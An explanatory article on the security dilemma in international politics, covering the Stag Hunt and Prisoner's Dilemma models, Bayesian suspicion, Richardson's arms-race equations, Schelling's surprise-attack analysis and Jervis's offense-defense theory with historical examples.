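# The security dilemma among fully rational actors

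## What the security dilemma is and why rationality is in question

The security dilemma is the idea, from the study of international politics, that actors who want only to be safe can make one another less safe. In the simplest case, two small neighboring countries each want only to keep the land they have, and no court or police force stands above them. Each must decide whether to raise an army. An army would protect a country against attack, but it could also attack the neighbor, and the neighbor knows that. Both governments would rather keep the money and live beside an unarmed neighbor. But if one arms for protection, the other has a new reason to arm, and the first may respond by arming further, which can leave both poorer and more afraid.

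Political scientists call the neighbors' situation anarchy, meaning that no authority can enforce agreements or protect the parties, not that there is disorder. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the dilemma as the fact that many of the things a state does for its own safety leave others less safe. Some precautions do not have this effect. In Jervis's examples, a householder who puts bars on the windows or avoids dark streets alarms only criminals. An army can alarm the neighbors because soldiers who can hold a border can often cross it too. A spiral may follow, in which each side's defensive response raises the other's fear or armament and prompts a further response. Neighbors can live with the dilemma for a long time without a spiral, and most of the theory concerns when spirals occur.

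Both countries in the example are security seekers, which means that they want only to keep what they have and would not expand if they were safe. A greedy actor would expand at others' expense even if it were safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) uses the word "greedy" because the more common terms "expansionist" and "aggressive" don't distinguish between two reasons for taking territory. A frightened state may seize a strip of borderland as a buffer, while a greedy state may seize it because it wants the land. A greedy state may also want safety, so the two types differ in what they would do if nothing threatened them, which outsiders rarely get to see. The distinction matters for policy. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024), the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and displays of resolve. Against an insecure state, the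 same measures can increase the fear that made it dangerous.

### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of the neighbors' problem. One, the Stag Hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but one who runs off after a rabbit gets a poorer meal and leaves the rest with nothing. Jervis ranked the outcomes for a state in the same order, from best to worst: everyone disarms, only that state is armed, everyone arms, and only that state is unarmed.

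Payoffs express this ranking as numbers that measure how much a neighbor values each outcome, all things considered. Staying unarmed counts as cooperating and arming as defecting. Each neighbor gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if it defects alone, 2 if both defect and 1 if it cooperates alone. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
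| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the first choice of both, but A cannot secure it alone, because cooperating gives A 4 if B also cooperates and 1 if B defects. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only when *p* is one half or more. At 60 percent, cooperating is worth 2.8 and defecting 2.6; at 40 percent, cooperating is worth 2.2 and defecting 2.4. Even a state that wants peace above everything should therefore arm if it thinks its neighbor is less than 50 percent likely to refrain from arming.

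The 50 percent figure comes from these particular payoffs, not from their ranking. If being caught unarmed means conquest, and the payoff for it drops from 1 to −5, the order of preference stays the same, but cooperating is the better choice only if the other side is at least 87.5 percent likely to cooperate too. Two states that trust each other enough to keep the peace under the original payoffs may therefore arm under the new ones.

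The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the top two places in the ranking. Each side now likes best to be the only one armed.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A's estimate *p* of the chance that B will cooperate does not affect A's best choice. Cooperating is worth 1 + 2*p* and defecting 2 + 2*p*, so defecting is always better by exactly 1. Both sides arm and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 that mutual cooperation brings. Jervis noted that a state in the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike one in the Stag Hunt, has offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. If A were certain that B would stay unarmed, A would stay unarmed too in the Stag Hunt but would arm to take advantage of B in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reassuring information can therefore preserve peace only in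 the Stag Hunt, at least when the parties play once. Jervis allows that cooperation can become rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma as well if the parties expect to keep meeting indefinitely.

Governments sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 in which W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. Nicholson favored building. He thought of a British railway as defensive and a Russian one as offensive, and Jervis remarks that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Which game the two empires were in depends on how Britain ranked that outcome.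 If Britain preferred it to building alone, it was in a Stag Hunt and had good reason to seek an understanding with Russia. If not, it was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Nicholson's conclusion follows.

Scholars do not all use "security dilemma" for the same game. Slantchev (2006), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, a review of Andrew Kydd's book of that title, observed that analyses of anarchy usually assume a Prisoner's Dilemma. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, reserve the term for games like the Stag Hunt and note that usage is inconsistent. The Stag Hunt better models two security seekers, since neither wants to exploit the other, but it fits only loosely. Jervis listed the security dilemma among the difficulties of international politics that the Stag Hunt lacks, presumably because a hunter who chases a rabbit deprives his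 companions of dinner but does not endanger them.

Glaser also found that a security seeker facing a greedy rival may come to want expansion as a means to its own safety, which gives it the preferences of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not change with the opponent, and he conceded that a proper treatment would need a multi-period game.

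### What full rationality assumes

Jervis gave several reasons why a hunter in the stag hunt might fear that another will defect, even though cooperation is every hunter's first choice. The other man might not understand the situation, or might lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, and either would be a failure of reason. But he might also suspect that someone else in the party is unreliable, and acting on a reasonable suspicion is rational. If he voices the suspicion, the others become more likely to defect, which makes his own defection more rational than it was before he spoke. The question about rationality is whether spirals come from failures of reason or from reasonable suspicion.

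In game theory, a rational actor chooses the action with the highest expected value given its beliefs, and revises those beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. It may be ignorant or cruel, and its beliefs may turn out false, so long as they were right on the evidence. It also has no special way of reasoning about other minds. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), treats the acts of other agents like chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world that one has degrees of belief about. The calculation with *p* above treats the neighbor this way.

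Correct revision follows Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation of the evidence by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Suppose A thinks B is 20 percent likely to be greedy, and that in a given year greedy neighbors always arm, while security seekers arm a quarter of the time out of caution. A then learns that B has armed. Out of 100 such neighbors, all 20 greedy ones would arm, and so would 20 of the 80 security seekers. Half of the neighbors that arm are greedy, so A's estimate should rise from 20 percent to 50 percent.

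With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this single piece of news changes A's best choice. Before it, B had a 60 percent chance of holding back in any year (80 percent times three quarters), so A did best to cooperate. Afterwards, if B's habits stay the same, the chance is 37.5 percent, so A does best to arm. A has reasoned without error, but there is an even chance that B wanted only to be safe.

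The example depends on security seekers arming less often than greedy actors. If they armed every year too, A would learn nothing from the news and its estimate would stay at 20 percent. Glaser made a similar point against Jervis, who had suggested that states assume the worst because they cannot read motives from military forces. Glaser answered that a state's estimate should not change without further information, and so Jervis "does not really explain how rational states can spiral". In the same year Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, noted how often scholars use psychological bias to explain growing suspicion, and argued that an arms buildup can rationally provoke fear without any bias. The example is consistent with his argument, but it assumes that security seekers arm a quarter of the time, when how often they arm ought to depend on how much they fear A.

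Equilibrium closes this gap by requiring that the players' expectations of one another be consistent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own while the others keep to theirs. Rationality alone does not guarantee one. If A thinks B is 70 percent likely to cooperate and B thinks A is only 30 percent likely to, then A stays unarmed and B arms, and each has made the best choice given its beliefs. This is not an equilibrium, because A would arm if it knew that B was arming.

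The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. The Stag Hunt has two in which neither player randomizes: both cooperate, or both defect. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, find this structure in Hobbes, who advised people to seek peace as far as they had hope of obtaining it, and otherwise to use all the advantages of war. Each half of this advice is the best response to a neighbor who follows the same half. Mutual armament is worse for both sides than mutual restraint, but neither side can improve matters by disarming alone. Hobbes expected war because he thought that some people take pleasure in conquest and that everyone else must therefore be aggressive in self-defense.

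### What each side knows about the other

Hobbes's reason matters only because nobody can be sure who those people are. An actor has private information when it knows something relevant that the others do not. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player privately knows its own willingness to attack. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's starker version, each player is either "normal", with Stag Hunt preferences, or "bad", meaning it always takes the aggressive action. Each player knows only its own type. They show that peace cannot be an equilibrium when the chance that the other side is bad is above a certain level. For payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that level is one half, the same 50 percent threshold as before, now applied to this chance.

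Common knowledge is the opposite extreme. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone know the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but this alone implies nothing about what any student thinks the others know.

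Between neighbors, what each state believes about the other's beliefs can decide the outcome. Suppose it is common knowledge that A is a security seeker and that A thinks B is 60 percent likely to be greedy. B is in fact a security seeker. A will arm, because it thinks B is at most 40 percent likely to hold back. B is certain that A seeks only security, but it foresees that A will arm, so it arms as well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that peace requires trust on both sides, and that a perfect reputation on one side does not protect even the state that has it. Glaser reached a related result without algebra. He argued that the dilemma disappears only if a state's adversary knows both that the state seeks only security and that the state does not fear the adversary, since a frightened security seeker may attack.

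That leaves open what a spiral requires when both neighbors are rational and want peace. It may still require one of them to misread the other's conduct. It may require a greedy party, in which case the neighbors' story is mostly hypothetical and most real arms races involve an aggressor. It may require only doubt about whether the other side is greedy, even if neither is. Or the situation may be sufficient by itself, so that two security seekers who know each other's aims perfectly would still arm. The remedy depends on the cause. Better judgment corrects mistakes, and arming may be the right response to a greedy neighbor. Doubt calls for proof of peaceful aims that a greedy actor would be unwilling to imitate. If the situation is sufficient, neither clear thinking nor proof of good intentions will stop the arming, and the neighbors would have to change how much they stand to lose by attacking,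 defending, or being caught without an army.

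## Early accounts of fear and arms races, 1950 to 1976

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, coined the phrase "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He attributed the dilemma to anarchy. Groups that fear attack, domination or annihilation gather power to escape the power of others, which compels the others to prepare for the worst and starts a "vicious circle". Herz thought the pattern held for individuals as well as groups, had appeared in most periods of known history, and had taken its extreme form in the nuclear standoff of his day.

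Herz's argument is weak in its step from doubt to arming. He wrote that competition follows because nobody in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, but some doubt does not always give a rational actor reason to arm. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, the payoff for being caught unarmed would have to fall from 1 to below −17 before a 5 percent chance that the rival would arm justified arming. Herz's argument is therefore strongest where a mistake could mean annihilation, one of the dangers he listed, and weaker for rivals who risk losing a province.

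In 1951, the British historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar predicament but gave it a psychological cause. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) explains that Herz traced fear to the structure in which groups live, whereas Butterfield thought it arose because people can't grasp how their own peaceful motives and defensive measures could look threatening to someone else. A government feels its own fear but can't enter into the fear it causes, which Butterfield called the "irreducible dilemma".

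Butterfield's mistake can greatly change what a state concludes. In the earlier example, A learned that B had armed and correctly raised its estimate that B was greedy from 20 percent to 50 percent. If A is so sure of its own good intentions that it can't imagine a peaceful neighbor arming against it, it will believe that only greedy neighbors arm, and the same news will raise its estimate to 100 percent. The mistake therefore accounts for only part of A's suspicion, the increase from 50 to 100 percent.

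Neither Herz nor Butterfield expected clear thinking to end the security dilemma. Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, places Herz among the postwar realists, who were pessimistic about reason's power to restrain violence between states. Herz saw an underlying irrationality in the fact that people depend on one another and yet may have to distrust and even destroy one another. The irrationality lies in the situation, because someone who distrusts others when distrust is necessary makes no error. Herz still thought understanding could help, and he came to regard knowledge of the security dilemma as critical to moderating the superpowers' rivalry. Butterfield held that historians could reconstruct what each side had intended only after the fighting ended, too late to help a statesman in a crisis. Booth and Wheeler consider even this too hopeful, because historians go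 on disagreeing about motives.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described arms races without mentioning motives at all. He used two equations:

dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

The two countries are X and Y. The quantities *x* and *y* are the sizes of their armaments and *t* is time, so *dx/dt* is the rate at which X's armaments grow, or shrink if it is negative. The number *k* measures how strongly X reacts to Y's weapons, and *l* how strongly Y reacts to X's. The terms *ax* and *by* slow the buildup. Arms cost money and wear people out, so the more a country has, the harder it is to add to them, and *a* and *b* set the strength of this effect. The terms *g* and *h* represent lasting grievances or ambitions, which would make each country arm even if the other had no weapons.

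The race settles at a stable level if *ab* is greater than *kl*. Suppose X adds one unit and keeps it. Y's armaments eventually rise by *l*/*b* units in response, and X's then rise by *k*/*a* units for each unit Y adds, so X ends up adding another *kl*/*ab* units. Each round of reaction is smaller than the last if *kl*/*ab* is less than one, and larger if it is more than one.

With *a* = *b* = *g* = *h* = 1 and *k* = *l* = 0.5, two countries that start with no arms build up until each has 2, where the pressure to arm (0.5 × 2 + 1) equals the brake (1 × 2). If they start with 10 each, they come down to 2. With *k* = *l* = 1.2, the two never balance, because the pressure to arm, 1.2*x* + 1, is greater than the brake, *x*, at every level *x*. Starting from no arms, each country then has about 32 after ten units of time and about 268 after twenty.

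An arms race can escalate even without any grievance. If *g* and *h* are zero and *k* = *l* = 1.2, two countries with no arms will stay unarmed, but if both acquire even a few, their armaments grow without limit. This is close to what Herz described.

However, the equations do not model choice. Each country reacts without comparing outcomes, forecasting the other's response or holding any belief about the other's aims. A greedy state and a frightened one with the same coefficients behave identically. X keeps reacting at a rate of 1.2 even when this leads to ruin, and the equations do not explain why a government that foresaw ruin would keep to that rate. Jervis's 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* traced the practice of explaining conflict as a spiral of misperception partly to Richardson's mathematics, although the equations do not represent perception.

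### Schelling's burglar

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational players could be victims of their expectations about each other. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defense research institute, and it became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling imagines taking a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. It seems that a temptation to shoot that is too small to make either man fire could grow with each layer of suspicion until one of them does. Schelling notes that two business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off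 with their joint funds are in the same position.

Schelling first considered giving each layer of suspicion its own probability and combining them all. He rejected this because no rule generates the series, so each number would be a separate guess. He then built a game in which each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if it holds back while the other attacks. These are the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in different units (subtract 2 and halve). He assumed that players will choose restraint if both see that mutual restraint is best for both. But he also gave each player some chance, known to both players, of attacking anyway because of irrationality, misjudged payoffs or an accident.

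Suppose each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake. If both choose restraint, each has an expected payoff of 0.64, because peace holds 64 percent of the time and the occasions when only one side attacks by mistake cancel out. A player who attacks instead catches the other unprepared 80 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of only 0.4, so both hold back. If the chances are 80 percent each, the expected payoff is 0.04 from mutual restraint and 0.1 from attacking, so both attack and get 0.

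In general, a player should hold back as long as the other's chance of attacking is less than 1 − *h*, where a successful surprise attack is worth *h* and suffering one is worth −*h*. Here *h* is 0.5, so the limit is one half. Raising the chance from 0 to 49 percent changes nobody's decision. At 51 percent for just one player, both attack, because the other strikes to protect itself and the first expects this. Extra layers of suspicion make no difference, because if the basic chance isn't enough to make either player attack, and both know that, neither needs to fear an attack in self-defense. Schelling got the same result when he made the players move in turn. Either the first to move attacks at once or nobody ever chooses to attack.

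Schelling argued that fears do compound when people respond to danger by becoming nervous. A frightened man is more likely to fire even though he would prefer not to. The other man sees this and becomes more frightened, so the danger rises on both sides. Schelling wrote that a simple pair of simultaneous differential equations, the form Richardson's model also takes, would capture the process. The equations work, he explained, because nobody involved is following a rule for choosing the best strategy.

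Schelling also described how calculating players can reach the same result. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, a rule that reduces one error increases the other. A side that comes to think an attack is more likely will usually demand less evidence before it launches, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. The other side then has reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either level off or keep escalating. Even where they level off, both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement is hard to enforce because neither can observe the other's rule for interpreting its radar. Schelling concluded that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to its rival's system.

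He also wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither would gain much from a surprise attack. In his formula, cutting *h* from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the tolerable chance of attack from 50 to 90 percent.

Schelling's warning-system model assumes that each side can see the other's basic chance of deliberate or irrational attack. He chose this assumption because otherwise he would have had to specify what each player guesses about the other's guesses. As a result, neither side in the model grows more doubtful about what the other wants, and the fear that compounds is fear of a false alarm.

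### Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, is largely about uncertainty over what the other side wants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on the relevant chapter, compares the book's two accounts of how wars begin. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behavior. The other state, angry or frightened, becomes more aggressive, and the first concludes that it was too mild. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a state makes the mistake of giving way. The other state takes the concessions for weakness, demands more, and dismisses the first state's warnings when it finally means them.

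The two models imply opposite responses to the same build-up. Booth and Wheeler describe the choice the British government faced in the mid-1930s, when Germany was rearming and Britain was unsure what the new Nazi regime intended. Confronting Germany might further provoke the nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had stirred up, but accepting its new military status might let it gain a lead if an arms race developed. The spiral model favors acceptance, the deterrence model favors confrontation, and the wrong policy would make matters worse. Britain had to choose before it knew that Germany was greedy.

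According to the teaching notes, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read concessions as weakness. But an aggressor that forgets its past aggression, as the notes suggest Germany did under Wilhelm II, may be safer to conciliate. The notes also warn against concessions that would strengthen the other side, since it could then take what had been out of reach.

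The deterrence model rests on strong assumptions, which Glaser (1992) listed in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*: the adversary is very greedy, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender is not greedy, reads concessions as weakness, and treats retreat on one issue as evidence about the rest. Glaser also objected that the two models leave out some kinds of adversary, above all the state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state may become more fearful if the defender is firm and more ambitious if the defender makes concessions.

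It is harder to say how much Jervis's 1976 account of the spiral depends on bias. His argument begins with anarchy and adds psychology, and Glaser observed that the chapter "emphasizes misperceptions". In the teaching notes' version, policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They then interpret the hostility they have provoked as malice, which is very close to the mistake Butterfield described.

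Jervis did not think such errors cancel out. CESRAN's *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis* quotes his complaint that scholars tended to treat misperceptions as "random accidents". Random errors would make a government too trusting about as often as too fearful, but the errors in the spiral model all increase its fear. In a later essay, *Psychology and Security*, Jervis wrote that American dealings with North Korea show how perceptual dynamics "can compound the security dilemma". If bias compounds the dilemma, some of the dilemma exists without it, but we can't tell how much from his wording.

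Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, thought that Jervis had failed to spell out what spirals consist of. In *Three Types of Spirals*, he separated spirals caused by blunders from those caused by the security dilemma alone. He counted the American advance in 1950 toward the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, as a blunder, because the United States did not realize that China considered it vital to keep American forces away. In a spiral caused by the security dilemma alone, nobody misperceives anything. A state knows that its measures threaten others and will provoke them, but it goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe.

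Van Evera describes a spiral of suspicion but doesn't derive it from what the two states want and believe. If each knows that the other is peaceful, it is unclear why they don't stop arming. If they don't know, he needs to explain why a new weapon should make a careful observer more suspicious, given that peaceful states buy weapons too. By 1976 nobody had shown that such a spiral can occur without bias. Jervis examined the conditions under which one side's defense threatens the other in 1978, and Kydd proved in 1997 that a spiral can occur without bias.

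## Jervis's 1978 theory of when defense threatens others

Herz traced the security dilemma to anarchy, but anarchy is the same everywhere, so it can't explain why some neighbors race to arm while others live for generations with small armies. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis asked why, given so gloomy a picture, we are not all dead. Under his definition, many but not all of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe, which leaves room for an answer. Most of the article is about which measures threaten others and how much.

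Britain's navy threatened other countries whatever Britain intended. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that strong could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary before the First World War, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis called the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but Britain could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

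### The four payoffs and the chance of cooperation

Jervis labels each outcome with two letters, the actor's own choice first. Mutual cooperation is CC, being exploited is CD, exploiting is DC and mutual defection is DD. In a Stag Hunt, an actor should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other side will cooperate is at least

*p*\* = (DD − CD) / [(DD − CD) + (CC − DC)]

An actor loses DD − CD by cooperating with someone who defects, and CC − DC by defecting against someone who cooperates. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both losses are 1, so *p*\* is one half. Jervis made his argument in words, but numerical examples show how each of his factors works.

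| Payoff that changes | Jervis's examples of what could change it | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| Mutual cooperation rises from 4 to 5 | Trade, or satisfaction in the other's prosperity | 33% |
| Exploiting falls from 3 to 2 | Land that is poor in raw materials or costly to garrison | 33% |
| Being exploited rises from 1 to 1.5 | Defensible borders, large size, protection against sudden attack | 33% |
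| Mutual defection falls from 2 to 1.5 | Wars that cost more, or that could bring revolution at home | 33% |

Making conflict more harmful to both sides can backfire between rivals who would like to exploit each other. If mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both, a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of Chicken, in which a player who expects the other to defect does best to give way. Each side then has reason to appear unwilling to give way. Jervis notes that large gains from cooperation allow the same tactic, as when de Gaulle threatened to break up the Common Market and got his way. Two security seekers do not have this problem, because neither wants to exploit the other. If mutual defection were worse for them than being exploited, each would do best to cooperate whatever the other did.

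At the starting values, a small change in any of the four payoffs has an equally large effect, but Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. He reasoned that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Most states are harder to kill than people, which Jervis considered one of the main reasons that international life is not worse. But an exploited state could still lose its independence, so the payoff for being exploited can be very low. With a payoff of −5, as in the earlier example, a state needs 87.5 percent confidence in its neighbor, compared with about 17 percent when the payoff is 1.8.

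A state that can survive being exploited doesn't have to defect merely because the other side might. It can wait to build up its forces until war looks likely, or even until after war has begun. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates thought that coming second would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People who agreed entirely about Soviet aims could still have disagreed about whether coming second was safe.

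Britain and Austria differed in the same way after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions and then stop him. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states, a claim British leaders rejected. Jervis concludes that Austria, unlike Britain, had to threaten or harm others to protect itself. The two governments could reach different policies without either reasoning worse than the other.

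A state whose low vulnerability comes from overwhelming strength does not reassure its neighbors, because it is free to exploit them. Jervis thought the best case was a state that would lose little if others cheated it but a great deal if cooperation broke down for good. He also recognized that governments want different amounts of security. In the 1920s, France was willing to give up more than Britain for extra security and kept a larger army, which Jervis thought may have provoked needless hostility.

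The remaining factor is *p*, the chance that the other side will cooperate. The other side faces the same kind of choice, so a state can raise *p* by improving the other's payoffs. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A Soviet government that felt less vulnerable would have less reason to strike in haste, although the United States would lose some of its power to coerce the Soviets. Jervis also recommended inspection, and dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and becomes visible before the next exchange.

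### What it costs to offset an attacker

Better payoffs make cooperation more likely, but Jervis thought that they "leave the heart of the problem untouched", because one state's gain in safety can still be another's loss. Whether this happens depends on the offense-defense balance and on offense-defense differentiation, meaning whether offense can be told apart from defense. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

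Jervis divides the offense-defense balance into two questions, which often have the same answer but matter at different times. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. Suppose A spends 100 on such forces, and offsetting them costs half as much. B spends 50 to restore its safety. B's new forces also threaten A somewhat, so A spends 25, B spends 12.50, and so on. A's total settles near 133 and B's near 67. If each offset instead costs 1.2 times as much as the forces it offsets, A's 100 leads B to spend 120, then A spends 144 and B about 173. The race never ends, and the tenth outlay is about 516.

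The race ends if offsetting an outlay costs less than the outlay itself, but it may still be expensive. If the offset costs 0.9 times as much, the totals settle near 526 and 474. Richardson's equations did not explain the strength of each reaction. Here it depends on the relative cost of offsetting, which governments can estimate and try to change.

The example assumes that each side responds only to the other's latest outlay and doesn't anticipate the next one. A government that could foresee the whole sequence at 1.2 might decide not to spend the first 100, if it trusted its neighbor not to start either. It might also conclude that war now would cost less than the race. The offset cost alone therefore doesn't determine what rational governments will do.

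### Whether to strike first

The other question is whether a state does better to attack with the forces it already has or to wait for an attack. The answer matters most in a crisis. If striking first brings a large advantage, any rise in tension gives each side a reason to attack before the other does. Schelling analyzed this reciprocal fear, and Jervis compares it to a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon. If defense has the advantage, a frightened state prepares to defend itself, because attacking would waste its forces. Several states can do this at once without alarming each other.

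When offense has the advantage, states also lose the option to wait and see. Jervis argued that when governments expect short, decisive wars, even a large, rich state cannot rely on its factories, because the war would end before the weapons reached the army. It must keep high levels of arms in peacetime, recruit allies in advance and react to ambiguous signs. War also looks more profitable to the likely winner.

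The answers to the two questions can differ. Britain and Germany had competed for years to build warships, but in 1914 neither navy rushed to attack the other in its ports, because submarines, mines and coastal guns protected the ports. So an arms race can be intense even when the forces involved give neither side a reason to strike first.

Geography and technology largely determine whether attack or defense has the advantage. Attackers usually have to cross open ground while defenders fire from cover, and oceans, mountains and buffer zones make attacking harder still. Jervis thought that anarchy would be much less of a problem if every state were a self-sufficient island. The effect of a weapon depends on where it is vulnerable. A bomber that is easy to destroy on its runway tempts its owner to use it early and the enemy to attack it, while one that is easy to shoot down only after takeoff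 creates neither temptation.

Governments have sometimes shifted the balance toward defense by agreement. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines but gone no farther, and an American fleet without fortified bases would have had trouble attacking Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Small differences in fleet size mattered to the bargain. At the naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and was offered 60, and its spokesman said that the ten-point difference would let the United States attack.

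Jervis admitted that the balance between offense and defense is hard to judge. Early studies of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defense, but later studies cast doubt on this. A state can't defend its cities against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argued that these weapons produce the same results as a strong defense, so long as each side's weapons can survive a first strike and destroy the attacker in return. Security is then fairly cheap, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by attacking first.

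### Telling defense from attack

Differentiation concerns whether the means that protect a state also let it attack. In the example with an offset cost of 1.2, the race continues because each state's response also threatens the other. If B could respond to A's spending of 100 by spending 120 on fortresses that can't move, A would face no new threat and the race would stop after that response. Jervis therefore thought that an advantage for defense can only ease the dilemma, whereas differentiation "comes close to abolishing it".

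Jervis listed three benefits of being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, assuming that defense is at least as strong as offense. Security seekers can recognize one another by the weapons they buy. An aggressor must build offensive weapons before it can attack, which gives others time to prepare. And states that want only to keep what they have can agree to ban offensive weapons, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933.

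Many interwar diplomats who tried to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones thought it could not be done. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis agreed that no simple definition works, but he sided with the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, who replied that many cases are clear even if the dividing line is not. Jervis's main test is mobility. Forts and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but cannot enter his territory. Tanks can do both, so Jervis asked which side would need them even if the other had none. He concluded that Germany would have, because nothing else could break through the French lines, while France would have needed tanks only if Germany had them.

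Even where the difference is clear, a security seeker may want offensive arms, for any of three reasons:

1. Offense may have such an advantage that protection by defensive forces costs too much.
2. The state may need to retake land that it loses at the start of a war.
3. It may have to carry the war to the enemy, either because the enemy will not make peace until it loses territory or because the state has promised to attack if the enemy attacks an ally.

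In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser added that the threat of a counterattack can help deter an attack. Greedy states also need defenses, to guard one border while they attack across another. In 1936, by Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not help them. A state's military purchases are therefore evidence of its aims but do not prove them.

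Jervis's clearest example of differentiation is the submarine-launched missile. Land-based missiles can destroy cities in retaliation, but they can also destroy the other side's land-based missiles in a first strike. If A builds more of them, B's missiles are in greater danger, so B has reason to build more too. Submarine-launched missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use against other submarines, which an attacker needs antisubmarine forces to find. A state that relied on these missiles and had no antisubmarine forces could retaliate but could not disarm its rival. If both sides did this, each could build as many missiles as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

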